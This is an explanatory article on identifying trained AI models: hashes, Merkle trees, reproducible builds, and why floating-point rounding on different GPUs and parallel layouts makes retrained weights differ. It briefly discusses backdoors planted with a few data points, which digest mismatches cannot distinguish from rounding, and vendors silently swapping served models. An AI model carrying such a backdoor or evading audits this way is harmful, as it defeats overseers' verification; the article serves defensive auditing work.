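# Hashes and the identity of trained AI models: why the same training gives different weights, and how a model can be identified without disclosing them

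## What does a hash identify, and what would it mean to identify a trained model?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input text into a reply. A developer obtains the weights through training, in which a program works through enormous amounts of text and adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer can publish the weights, sell access to them or keep them secret, and other people may need to know which model they are dealing with. A regulator may have examined one model and want to be sure that the company still uses it. A hospital may have downloaded a published model and worry that someone altered the copy. People have long used cryptographic hashes to answer such questions about ordinary software. For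 trained models, they can answer only some of these questions with hashes, largely because of how computer chips round numbers when they add.

### Hash functions

A hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies several such functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). One of them, SHA-256, accepts any input shorter than $2^{64}$ bits and returns 256 bits. That limit is about 2.3 million terabytes, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes.

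SHA-256 pads the input and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. It starts from eight fixed 32-bit words and works through the blocks in order, mixing each block with the eight current words using rotations, bitwise logic and addition. The eight words that remain after the last block are the digest. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, and the additions discard anything beyond 32 bits, so no rounding occurs and a phone and a supercomputer get the same digest from the same file.

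There are far more possible inputs than digests, so some inputs must share a digest. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three tasks that should be computationally infeasible: finding any two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance), finding an input that produces a given digest (preimage resistance), and finding a second input with the same digest as a given input (second-preimage resistance).

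The difficulty of swapping a weights file without changing its digest depends on who is cheating. An outsider who wants to replace a published file with a doctored one needs a second preimage. By NIST's formula, finding one for a 3.2-gigabyte file hashed with SHA-256 would take roughly $2^{230}$ trial hashes. A dishonest developer can prepare both files, one to show inspectors and one to use, and so needs only a collision. That takes about $2^{128}$ trials, which is still far out of reach, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of digests. These figures are estimates, and new attacks can lower them. NIST deprecated SHA-1, an older hash function, in 2011, partly because Wang and colleagues had found an attack on it.

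A small change to a hash function's input should also change its digest substantially. *SHA-1 and the Strict Avalanche Criterion* (2016) tests SHA-1 against a demanding version of this requirement, under which flipping one input bit should change half of the digest's bits on average. For a 256-bit digest, that means 128 bits. If each bit changes independently with probability one half, the number that change will almost always be between about 100 and 156.

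But the digests of two unrelated files also differ in about 128 places, so the distance between two digests doesn't show how much the files differ. If two weights files differ only in the last bit of one number out of a trillion, their digests are as far apart as those of two rival companies' models. This makes hashes useful for detecting tampering, but they can't show that two models are nearly the same.

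### Many pieces under one digest

A single digest of a huge file has a practical drawback: checking any part of the file means hashing the whole. A Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, removes it. Suppose that a file consists of four blocks, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. Write $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two strings end to end. The owner computes

$$a = H(A),\quad b = H(B),\quad c = H(C),\quad d = H(D),$$

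$$p = H(a \,\|\, b),\quad q = H(c \,\|\, d),\quad r = H(p \,\|\, q),$$

and publishes only $r$, the root. Someone who later receives block $C$ can check it with two further digests, $d$ and $p$. She hashes $C$ to get $c$, hashes $c$ with $d$ to get $q$, hashes $p$ with $q$, and compares the outcome with $r$. She has not seen $A$, $B$ or $D$. To pass off a false $C$, a cheat would have to break the hash function somewhere along that path.

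The saving grows with the size of the file. Checking one block in a file of about a million takes 20 accompanying digests, 640 bytes in all. If the blocks were the layers of a model, the owner could show one layer and prove that it belongs to a model whose root she published earlier. Both sides must agree on how to divide the file, because the same data in eight blocks instead of four gives a different root.

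### Reproducible builds

A compiler translates the source code that people write into the binary file that a computer executes. A digest on the publisher's website lets a user check that a downloaded binary is the publisher's, but not that it corresponds to the source code. An attacker who controls the compiling machine can add code to the binary without changing the source.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. Builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. Compilers and packaging tools may write the date and time or the path of the build folder into the file, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. To make a build reproducible, programmers remove these sources of variation one at a time or set them to fixed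 values.

A digest can then also be used to tie a program to its source. Anyone can compile the source, hash the result and check that it matches the published digest. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes how several third parties can rebuild a program independently and reach a consensus on the correct result, so that any deviating copy becomes suspect. Treating a mismatch as suspect works only because honest builders always get the same result, and this part of the argument is harder to apply to AI models.

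A match still does not show that the source is harmless, and if everyone uses the same corrupt compiler, they will all get the same corrupt binary.

### What a training run produces

The natural analogy for training is compilation, with the recipe as the source code and the weights as the binary. The recipe is everything that specifies the run: the code, the data and their order, the settings, and the random seed, a starting number from which the program derives all its random choices.

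For example, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a training run by Gensyn, a company working on verifiable machine learning. The model has 1.61 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The weights began as random numbers close to zero. At each step of the main phase, 48 graphics processors (GPUs) together processed 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicted every next token. The program measured how wrong the predictions were and calculated the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, then adjusted every weight slightly. The run took 80,957 steps and nearly 28 days of computing. The program skipped ten of the updates because the gradients had become abnormally large, and the rule for skipping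 updates is part of the recipe.

The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each one holds the weights at that moment and the optimizer's state, which consists of two running averages for each weight. At the precision that Donaghy and colleagues used, these averages take up about four times as much space as the weights. They are needed to continue the training exactly as it would have gone, but not to get replies from the model.

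In safetensors, a common format for weights files (documented on docs.rs), the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is structured text that lists each array of numbers by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. The raw numbers follow the header. For example, a 1 × 16 × 256 array of 16-bit numbers occupies 8,192 bytes. The numbers contain no readable record of the data or code that produced them.

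### Three meanings of "the same model"

Someone who asks whether this is the same model may be asking whether two files are identical, whether the weights came from the training recipe the developer describes, or whether those weights are the ones now answering a user.

A digest identifies a file. The developer publishes the digest of a weights file, perhaps with a digital signature that shows who issued it, and anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the digest and compare. Donaghy and colleagues had to restart their run several times from earlier checkpoints, and they confirmed each restart by comparing hashes on the steps that both segments covered. Because a digest depends on the file's exact bytes, it is a slightly too strict test of whether two files hold the same weights. The safetensors format allows padding with spaces at the end of the header, so two files with the same numbers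 but different padding have different digests.

The analogy with compilation fails on the question about the recipe. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, a user who follows an ordinary published recipe exactly still ends up with slightly different weights, because chips round after each addition and different hardware adds in a different order. Many machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which makes a run repeat exactly on the same machine with the same software, but an auditor will usually have a different machine. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that training in a 4-bit number format can give different results from identical inputs when the work is split differently among GPUs, or when the GPUs come from another vendor.

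Slightly different weights have entirely different digests. If an auditor retrains a model and the digest doesn't match, she learns almost nothing, because an honest developer's run would fail to match too. People worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by some trigger in the input. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant one with only a few data points, and a mismatched digest doesn't show whether the weights differ because of a backdoor or because of rounding.

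This is true of ordinary training, but there are exceptions. Gensyn built its run so that anyone can replay any step on NVIDIA or Apple GPUs or on an ordinary processor and get the same bits, but it takes about five times as long as a well-optimised conventional setup. Rhyner and colleagues obtained identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA chips with much less overhead, though only over 200 steps, a tiny fraction of a full run. When training is reproducible in this way, a digest can again tie the weights to the recipe.

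### A standard borrowed from free software

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) draws on the history of software licences to propose how strict the link between a model's training recipe and its weights should be. Copyleft, best known from the GNU General Public License, lets others copy and change a program, provided that any version they distribute carries the same terms and includes the source code. Hatta argues that this condition had force only because source and binary correspond, meaning that users can in principle derive whatever they run from source they are allowed to read.

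That correspondence does not hold for AI models. Hatta lists seven things that jointly determine a model's behaviour: the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain, the hardware, and the weights. The weights are themselves the product of the other six. Even a release in the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, with all 17 of its components public, does not ensure that someone who rebuilds the model will get identical weights. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative issued in October 2024, requires only enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

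Hatta applies the standard used for reproducible builds, that the declared inputs must give the declared weights bit for bit, "either directly or after a known-equivalent transformation". The developer must list every input in machine-readable form, including the exact corpus and the optimizer's state at each checkpoint, and describe the toolchain and hardware in a way that others can verify by hash. If hardware affects the numbers, the developer must either name the hardware or supply software that removes its influence. Because few users will ever retrain a large model, Hatta says independent bodies should retrain it, or at least run it again, and publish digests of the results. Two further requirements apply to hypothetical systems that modify themselves. The first is a signed log of every modification. The second is that the system remain verifiable after the modifications, which Hatta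 describes as an open research problem.

Where full determinism is infeasible because of scale, the proposal lets the developer instead declare a numerical tolerance and the statistical test that certifies it. Hatta expects this exception to matter in practice, since he concedes that full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model is not a meaningful demand on most actors at 2026 prices. He suggests starting with small models and letting third parties rebuild only samples of the training. But with a tolerance, matching digests are no longer the test of whether two models are the same. Someone has to decide how far apart two sets of weights can be and still count as one model, and Hatta gives no figure. A margin wide enough to allow for rounding differences might also allow a small deliberate change.

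### The model behind the service

Most people don't have the weights of the model they use. They send text to a company's servers and receive text back, and the company decides what runs there. Hatta notes that the vendor can change the model or silently add behaviour that the user cannot audit. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar complaint about closed models, and cite an Anthropic help page that explains why Claude switched models during a user's conversation.

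A digest does not help such a user, because she has no file to hash. If the company publishes a digest, she cannot check that it matches the weights in the server's memory, and a company that had swapped the model could keep publishing the old digest. Reproducible training does not solve this problem, because it links a set of weights to a recipe without showing which weights the server has loaded. The same problem arises when another firm hosts an openly published model, since the original's digest is public but the customer sees only the server's replies.

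She also cannot check the service by comparing its replies word for word with those of a trusted copy, because the right weights can give different replies on different equipment. When Rhyner and colleagues spread one language model over four GPUs instead of two, some of its next-token predictions changed, even before any training and with the program always choosing the likeliest token. Evidence about a running service has to come from the machine itself, such as a chip's signed statement of what it has loaded, or from a comparison of replies that allows for some legitimate variation.

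## Why do two chips give different answers to the same sum?

A computer stores each weight, gradient and intermediate result in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. Almost every calculation produces more digits than will fit, so the chip rounds the result, and different chips round at different points in a long calculation. For 32-bit numbers, a single rounding changes a result by at most about one part in ten million, but that is enough to change the last bits of a weight, and therefore the whole digest.

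### Floating-point numbers

Floating-point numbers are scientific notation in base two. Each has a sign, a string of digits (the significand) and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. Chips normally choose the exponent so that the significand is at least 1 and less than 2. Its leading digit is then always 1, and the format saves a bit by leaving it out. If $s$ is the sign bit, $f$ the stored digits and $e$ the stored exponent, the value is

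$$x = (-1)^s \times 1.f \times 2^{\,e-b}$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset that allows for negative exponents. It is 15 in the 16-bit format FP16, and 127 in the 32-bit format FP32 and in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as FP32 with far fewer digits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored digits | Gap just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
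| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. FP16 numbers just above 1 are about a thousandth apart, but those between 32,768 and 65,504 are 32 apart. When an exact result falls in a gap, IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires the chip by default to return the nearest representable number. If two are equally near, the chip must return the one whose last bit is zero.

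### Why the grouping matters

Because the chip rounds after every addition, the total can depend on which numbers it adds first. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme illustrate this in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* with decimal numbers that have only one significant digit. In the sum 7 + 4 − 5, adding 7 and 4 first gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Computing 4 − 5 first gives −1, and adding that to 7 gives 6, the correct answer.

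The same thing happens in FP16 with 65504, −65504 and 1, an example from Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 65504 - 65504 = 0$$

In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −65503. The nearest FP16 numbers are −65504 and −65472, so the chip returns −65504 and the 1 disappears.

Both answers comply with IEEE 754, which fixes the result of each single addition but not which additions a program should perform to total a list. The definition of a matrix product also leaves the grouping open, because grouping makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Seventeen numbers can be bracketed in more than 35 million ways without changing their order, and these may not all give the same floating-point total. Programmers and chip designers choose the grouping, called the reduction order, mostly for speed.

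*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by adding up lists of random 64-bit numbers, then shuffling each list and adding it again. The two totals differed by about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ for 100 numbers and by up to $4 \times 10^{-13}$ for a million. These differences are tiny, but CP2K, a program for quantum-mechanical simulation, has correctness tests that allow an error of only $10^{-14}$.

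Schlögl and his co-authors ran the same trained image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 different machines and got up to 26 different outputs. On ordinary processors, the main cause was differences in how many numbers the processor handles at once, which changes the order in which it adds them. The predicted label rarely changed, so standard accuracy figures would not have revealed the differences.

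### Inside a Tensor Core

Training or running a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplication. To get one entry of the product, the chip multiplies a row of one matrix by a column of the other, number by number, and adds up the results. NVIDIA's GPUs have special units for this, the Tensor Cores. A single instruction multiplies two 16 × 16 tiles and adds the result to a third tile that holds running totals in FP32. For each of the 256 entries, the chip calculates

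$$d = c + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{16}, \qquad p_k = a_k b_k$$

where $c$ is the running total, or accumulator. If the rows are longer than sixteen numbers, the software repeats the instruction with $d$ as the new $c$.

Tensor Cores do not follow IEEE 754 here. Doing so would mean rounding after every multiplication and addition, which Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, describe as relatively expensive in hardware and perhaps not worth the cost for AI, which tends to tolerate rounding errors. A Tensor Core instead adds many terms in one go:

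1. It multiplies each pair of numbers exactly. A product of two FP16 numbers has at most 22 significant digits, and FP32 has room for 24.
2. It finds the term with the largest exponent.
3. It shifts all the other terms to the right until their binary points line up with that one, and drops any digits that fall off the end of the register.
4. It adds the aligned digits as whole numbers, which involves no rounding.
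5. It converts the sum back to a normal floating-point number and cuts it to the length of FP32.

NVIDIA does not document how many terms go into one such sum or how long the register is. Badash and colleagues worked out both by sending carefully chosen numbers to the Tensor Cores and examining the results.

To find the reduction order, they picked a group of terms and gave them large values, $2^{20}$ and $-2^{20}$, that cancel out. All the other terms were $2^{-20}$. If the chip adds up the group before it brings in anything else, the large values have already cancelled and the result is the same as if the group had been zero. If an outside term joins too early, it falls off the end of the register and the result changes. They repeated this for every possible group. On Ampere, the generation of the A100 chip, only one group with more than one member passed, namely the accumulator and the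 first eight products. The chip therefore works in two stages:

$$g = T(c + p_1 + \dots + p_8), \qquad d = T(g + p_9 + \dots + p_{16})$$

where $T$ stands for steps 2 to 5 above. On Hopper, the generation of the H100, all sixteen products and the accumulator go into a single sum.

To measure the length of the register, Badash and colleagues summed the products 1, −1 and $2^{-k}$, increasing $k$ until the last product vanished from the result. On Ampere, $2^{-24}$ survived and $2^{-25}$ did not. They call this a 24-bit significand, and report 25 bits for Hopper. Khattak and Mikaitis tested the same generations separately and also found 24 and 25, counting the places after the binary point.

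The chip cuts off the extra digits without rounding the last one that remains. Badash and colleagues tested this by setting the small term to three quarters of $2^{-24}$. Rounding to the nearest value would have given $2^{-24}$, but the chip returned 0. A small negative term also gave 0, which rules out rounding down. The final conversion to FP32 also cuts off digits. When they added 3 to 37,748,736, where FP32 numbers are 4 apart, the result was still 37,748,736.

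### One sum on six kinds of chip

Suppose the first three products are 1, −1 and $2^{-25}$, and the rest are zero. The exact total is $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. Ampere returned 0 when Badash and colleagues tested it, because in a register that starts at 1 the small term needs a 25th place, and Ampere has only 24. Hopper has a 25th place, so it should return $2^{-25}$. This is an inference, because Badash and colleagues do not report running the sum on Hopper, but separate measurements by Khattak and Mikaitis support it.

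Hopper's longer register does not make it more accurate on every input. If the small term is $2^{-26}$ and comes ninth instead of third, the recovered designs imply the opposite outcome. On Ampere, 1 and −1 cancel in the first stage and the small term is added in the second, so it survives. On Hopper, the small term shares a register with the 1 and needs a 26th place, so it is lost.

AMD's equivalent units, called Matrix Cores, differ between generations. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) examined three of them in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*. The MI100 adds the terms of a group exactly and rounds once at the end. The MI250 adds them in pairs and rounds each partial sum to the nearest FP32 number. The MI300X aligns and cuts the terms much as NVIDIA's chips do, but it adds the accumulator only after summing the products, and it rounds the final result to the nearest value.

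| Chip | Products per group (FP16) | How the chip adds them | 1, −1, $2^{-25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | aligned, cut after 23 places | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | aligned, cut after 24 places | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | aligned, cut after 25 places | $2^{-25}$ |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | exactly | $2^{-25}$ |
| AMD MI250 | 4 | in pairs, rounding each time | $2^{-25}$ |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | aligned, cut after 24 places | 0 |

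Only the result for Ampere, the A100's generation, was measured. The others follow from the designs that the two Khattak papers describe. The order of the products also matters. If they are 1, $2^{-25}$ and −1, in that order, the MI250 should return 0, because 1 + $2^{-25}$ rounds to 1 before −1 is added.

All of this happens within one instruction, and Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make these units give the same results on different devices.

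### Fused multiply-add

A chip can calculate $a \times b + c$ in two ways. It can multiply, round the product, add $c$ and round again. Or it can keep the exact product, add $c$ and round only once, which is a fused multiply-add. Take $a = b = 1 + 2^{-13}$ and $c = -(1 + 2^{-12})$ in FP32. The exact product is

$$a \times b = 1 + 2^{-12} + 2^{-26}$$

FP32 has only 23 places after the binary point, so rounding the product removes its last term, and adding $c$ then gives 0. The fused version returns $2^{-26}$. Both versions follow IEEE 754, and which one a program uses depends on the processor and the compiler.

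The Tensor Cores that work on 64-bit numbers are chains of fused multiply-adds, in the order $((c + p_1) + p_2) + \dots$, and they follow the standard. Khattak and Mikaitis determined the order by adding 1 and two copies of $2^{-53}$ in different positions. The sum of 1 and $2^{-53}$ is exactly halfway between two 64-bit numbers and rounds to 1, so the small terms affect the result only if they are added together first. That happened only when they were in $c$ and $p_1$. Khattak and colleagues found the same kind of chain in the FP32 units of all three AMD generations. These units are predictable, but AI developers mostly use the 16-bit ones because they are faster.

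### Very small and very large numbers

The smallest positive number that FP16 can hold with its usual leading 1 is $2^{-14}$, or about 0.00006. Smaller numbers, down to $2^{-24}$, are called subnormal and are stored without the leading 1, with fewer and fewer significant digits. Some chips keep subnormals, and others replace them with zero to save circuitry. The MI250 replaces them, so when Khattak and colleagues multiplied $2^{-24}$ by 1 on it, the result was 0. The MI100, the MI300X and NVIDIA's Tensor Cores keep them. BF16 has a much wider range, so its subnormals begin only below about $10^{-38}$.

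A chip that keeps subnormals may still treat them differently from other numbers. Badash and colleagues found that when a Tensor Core multiplies a subnormal number by a large one, it does not restore the leading 1 before adding. The product then takes up more of the register than its size requires, so small terms added to it are more likely to be cut off.

BF16 products can exceed the largest FP32 number, which is just under $2^{128}$. Ampere can handle such products in the middle of a sum, and it correctly returned $2^{127}$ when adding the products $2^{128}$, $-2^{128}$ and $2^{127}$. The MI250 converts each product to FP32 before adding, and it returned NaN ("not a number") for the sum of $2^{128}$ and $-2^{128}$.

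### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

Anyone who knows the rules of a Tensor Core can write a program that follows them using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same results on every computer. Badash and colleagues built such simulators for three NVIDIA generations (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace, which they found to behave like Ampere). They compared the simulators' output with that of the real chips on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 tiles (25.6 million sums), and every bit matched.

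How much a random test proves depends on the numbers it draws. Khattak and Mikaitis reconstructed the models of Tensor Cores from earlier studies, which had relied on hand-picked tests, and found that the best of them still disagreed with the A100 on 15.5 percent of random FP16 sums. With very small BF16 numbers, the same model disagreed in only a few cases per 100,000, and for some ranges of inputs it never disagreed. The earlier studies had missed that Tensor Cores do not put a product into standard floating-point form before adding it. On the V100, for example, adding two copies of $2^{-23}$ to 2.25 gives a different total depending on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or from 1 × 2.25.

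Hand-picked tests can find only the features that someone thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis corrected another error, affecting very small BF16 numbers, only after a GitHub user reported a mismatch. The AMD chips are just as hard to model. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models ten GPU architectures from NVIDIA and AMD. The paper gives 31 places for one step on the MI300X, but Khattak and colleagues found that both the hardware and the released code have 32.

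Hawkeye's tests did find the untidied products, which counts in its favour. Hawkeye also arrived at the same limits for very small numbers as Khattak and Mikaitis (−132 for Ampere and −133 for Hopper), and two groups are unlikely to make the same mistake about such an obscure detail.

An emulator could be useful to an auditor because the company that runs the model doesn't have to slow down its GPUs or change its code. The auditor repeats the calculation later on her own processor, and any difference in the matrix products then points to a different calculation, since rounding can no longer explain it. But emulation is slow. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices took 40 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop and desktop chip. Training takes roughly three multiply-adds per weight for every token, so one training step of the size used in Gensyn's 1.61-billion-weight run would take such a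 chip about half a year. Badash and colleagues present these times as a baseline and suggest that a version for GPUs could be faster. An auditor could also check only a small sample of the work.

Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, not a whole training run. It covers FP16, BF16 and FP8 (an 8-bit format) on some NVIDIA chips, and the auditor has to know which kind of chip did the original work. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulators into a complete model, and they expect operations such as attention, in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, to need more reverse engineering. An auditor would also need to know the reduction order outside the Tensor Cores, which depends on how the software divides the matrices into tiles, thread scheduling and the number of chips.

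## What else in a training run differs from one machine to another?

A Tensor Core adds at most sixteen products at a time, but one entry of a matrix product in a large language model can be a sum of several thousand products, and a gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. Software divides these long sums into pieces, and it does not divide them the same way on every machine. Other parts of the software change the inputs by drawing different random numbers or reading the training data in a different order.

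### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

A training run is deterministic if the same machine and software give the same bits every time. It is bitwise reproducible if different machines also give the same bits, including machines with chips from other makers. Rounding inside a Tensor Core can break only bitwise reproducibility, because a given chip cuts off the same digits on every run.

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's GPUs, uses "reproducible" for a weaker property than either of those above. It calls a run reproducible if fixed seeds give the same trajectory on the same hardware and software.

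### Threads that finish in a different order

A GPU runs a kernel as thousands of threads. On NVIDIA chips, up to 1,024 threads form a block, which stays on one of the chip's processing units until it finishes. When blocks on different units each hold part of the same sum, the easiest way to combine the parts is atomic addition. Each block adds its part to a shared total in memory as soon as it is ready, and the hardware keeps the additions from interfering with each other.

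In *Determinism in Deep Learning*, a talk on NVIDIA's work in this area, Riach (2019) gives an example in which a shared total starts at 1 and two groups of threads add 5 and 4. The total is 6 or 5 after the first addition, depending on which group arrives first, and 10 after the second either way. With longer numbers and many more groups, the chip rounds at different points, so the last bits of the total depend on timing.

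In language model training, this happens mainly in the backward pass of attention. In the forward pass, the model compares a query from each token with keys from other tokens and takes a weighted sum of their values. The backward pass then calculates gradients from the last layer to the first, and each query's gradient is a sum over all the keys. FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, divides the keys among the processing units, so each unit computes part of every query's sum. By default, the units combine these parts with atomic additions.

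Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, ran the same backward pass ten times on the same inputs. On average, the largest deviation in any gradient was $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ with the mask that language models use and $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ without it. The deviation was zero when the order of addition was fixed. Forward passes are less of a problem because, according to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), they rarely use atomic additions in current language models.

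A bug can also make results depend on timing. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a training run on a thousand GPUs at ByteDance in which a kernel sometimes corrupted a few rows of a gradient because of a race between two of its operations. Engineers spent five days on it without finding the cause. When Zhou and colleagues compared the run with a correct one, the losses were identical up to step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. Their method first removes every harmless source of variation, so any remaining difference points to a bug or a faulty chip.

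### Which kernel runs

Several kernels can carry out the same matrix multiplication, and they add in different orders. Suppose that a kernel has to add eight numbers and gives each thread a run of consecutive ones. With two threads, the grouping is

$$\big(((x_1+x_2)+x_3)+x_4\big) + \big(((x_5+x_6)+x_7)+x_8\big)$$

and with four threads it is

$$\big((x_1+x_2)+(x_3+x_4)\big) + \big((x_5+x_6)+(x_7+x_8)\big).$$

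Both are deterministic, but they can give different bits. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, identify three settings that change the grouping inside a block: the number of threads, the number of values each thread holds and the number of thread groups. Some other settings affect only speed. For example, a kernel can load data for later steps while it calculates the current one, without changing the order of addition.

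cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, automatically chooses a kernel from the dimensions of the matrices, by rules that NVIDIA doesn't publish. For small batches it may use a method called split-K, which gives parts of the same sum to different blocks of threads. Yang and colleagues worked out cuBLAS's order of addition through experiments and wrote kernels that matched its results bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS.

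Other programs time several algorithms and keep the fastest. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural-network operations, has an optional feature that does this for convolutions. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the machine-learning framework's documentation, noise in the timing can lead to different choices on the same machine. On different hardware, a different algorithm may actually be the fastest.

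Software updates can change the arithmetic too. GPU programs often reach the user in an intermediate form that the driver translates when it loads them. Yang and colleagues point out that a new driver can therefore change the bits of the results even if the program stays the same. After Riach had fixed everything else he could find, one of his runs still differed from its repeat every few thousand steps. Changing the graphics card didn't help, but updating the driver did.

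### Splitting a sum across chips

A large model needs many chips, and developers divide the work among them in several ways. In data parallelism, every chip holds the whole model and processes some of the passages in the batch. A single chip processing 32 passages adds up all 32 contributions to each gradient. If eight chips share those passages equally, each adds up four contributions, and the chips then add the eight partial sums. The smaller batch on each chip may also cause the library to use a different kernel.

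Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices themselves. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, show that its effect depends on the direction of the cut. Let $X$ be the inputs to a layer, $W$ its weights and $C$ the number of chips. If the program cuts $W$ into blocks of columns, each chip calculates complete entries of the result, and the program only has to put them side by side:

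$$XW = [\,XW_1 \;\; XW_2 \;\; \cdots \;\; XW_C\,]$$

No sum crosses from one chip to another, so $C$ doesn't affect the order of addition. If the program cuts $W$ into blocks of rows instead, and $X$ into matching blocks of columns, each chip has only part of every sum:

$$XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + \dots + X_CW_C$$

Now $C$ determines where one partial sum ends and the next begins. Language models usually alternate the two cuts, because a column-cut layer outputs exactly the pieces that a row-cut layer needs as input. The row-cut layers are the last in each attention block and the last in each feed-forward block.

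Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on finished models generating text. They gave several models the same mathematics problems and random seeds, but varied the number of chips (1, 2, 4 or 8) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). On one set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced a different text for every problem in each of the twelve set-ups. Changing only the number of chips made its accuracy vary by more than 4 percent, or roughly one right answer.

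Kernels designed to be independent of the batch size reduced the average to 7.87 different texts. They gave the same text for all three batch sizes on one chip, and also on two, but not on four or eight, so the twelve set-ups could produce at most eight different texts. To remove the remaining differences, Zhang and colleagues fixed the grouping of the whole sum as a balanced tree, like the second formula for eight numbers above. Two chips can each calculate half of that tree, or four chips a quarter each, and the final additions between chips complete the same tree. With both changes, all twelve set-ups produced the same text. Generating it took 22 to 63 percent longer than with ordinary kernels, although Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet optimised theirs.

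Their experiments covered text generation and a small reinforcement-learning run, but not pretraining, where data parallelism matters more. When a finished model generates text, each data-parallel chip answers its own requests independently, but in training the chips have to add up their gradients.

Context parallelism divides the tokens of one long passage among chips. The gradient of each weight is a sum over tokens, so this also splits the gradient into partial sums. If the keys and values for one query are on several chips, the attention result for that query may also be put together from parts.

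Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and Zhang and colleagues find that it leaves generated text unchanged. But it could affect training if the program adds up the size of the gradient over all layers to check for abnormally large updates, because that sum then runs across chips.

Some layouts avoid the problem by never splitting a sum between GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues got the same bits on one GPU and on four partly because their four-GPU layout divides the output rows and the attention heads instead.

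A layout can also change the training rule. Mixture-of-experts models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers often limit how many tokens an expert may accept and drop the excess, and many programs apply this limit separately on each machine. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small models of this kind with one limit for the whole batch and with a separate limit in each of eight processes. The models dropped 1.2 percent of token-to-expert assignments with the single limit and 1.8 percent with the separate limits. After eight training steps, per-machine rules had changed the models' predictions about 400 times as much as a layout that only rearranged the additions.

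Xin also confirmed that repeating three training steps with the same layout gave identical weights. Even on ordinary processors, changing the number of threads had about as much effect as changing the layout.

### How chips combine their partial sums

When chips have to add their partial results and all need the total, they carry out an operation called all-reduce. In one common version the chips form a ring. Each list of gradients is cut into as many segments as there are chips, and each segment starts at a different chip and picks up one contribution at each stop. With four chips, the sums for two of the segments might be

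$$((a_1+a_2)+a_3)+a_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad ((b_2+b_3)+b_4)+b_1,$$

where the subscript gives the chip that a contribution comes from. A tree-shaped all-reduce would group the same numbers in pairs. The order therefore depends on the algorithm, on the wiring between the chips and on where a gradient falls in the list.

Its place in the list can vary too, because programs pack many small gradients into one message to save time. Riach found that training with Horovod, a tool for using several GPUs, was deterministic on two GPUs but not on more. Horovod packed gradients as they became ready, and the packing apparently changed from step to step. This didn't affect runs on two GPUs because adding two numbers in either order gives the same result. Turning off the packing made runs on more than two GPUs deterministic.

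### Random numbers and the order of the data

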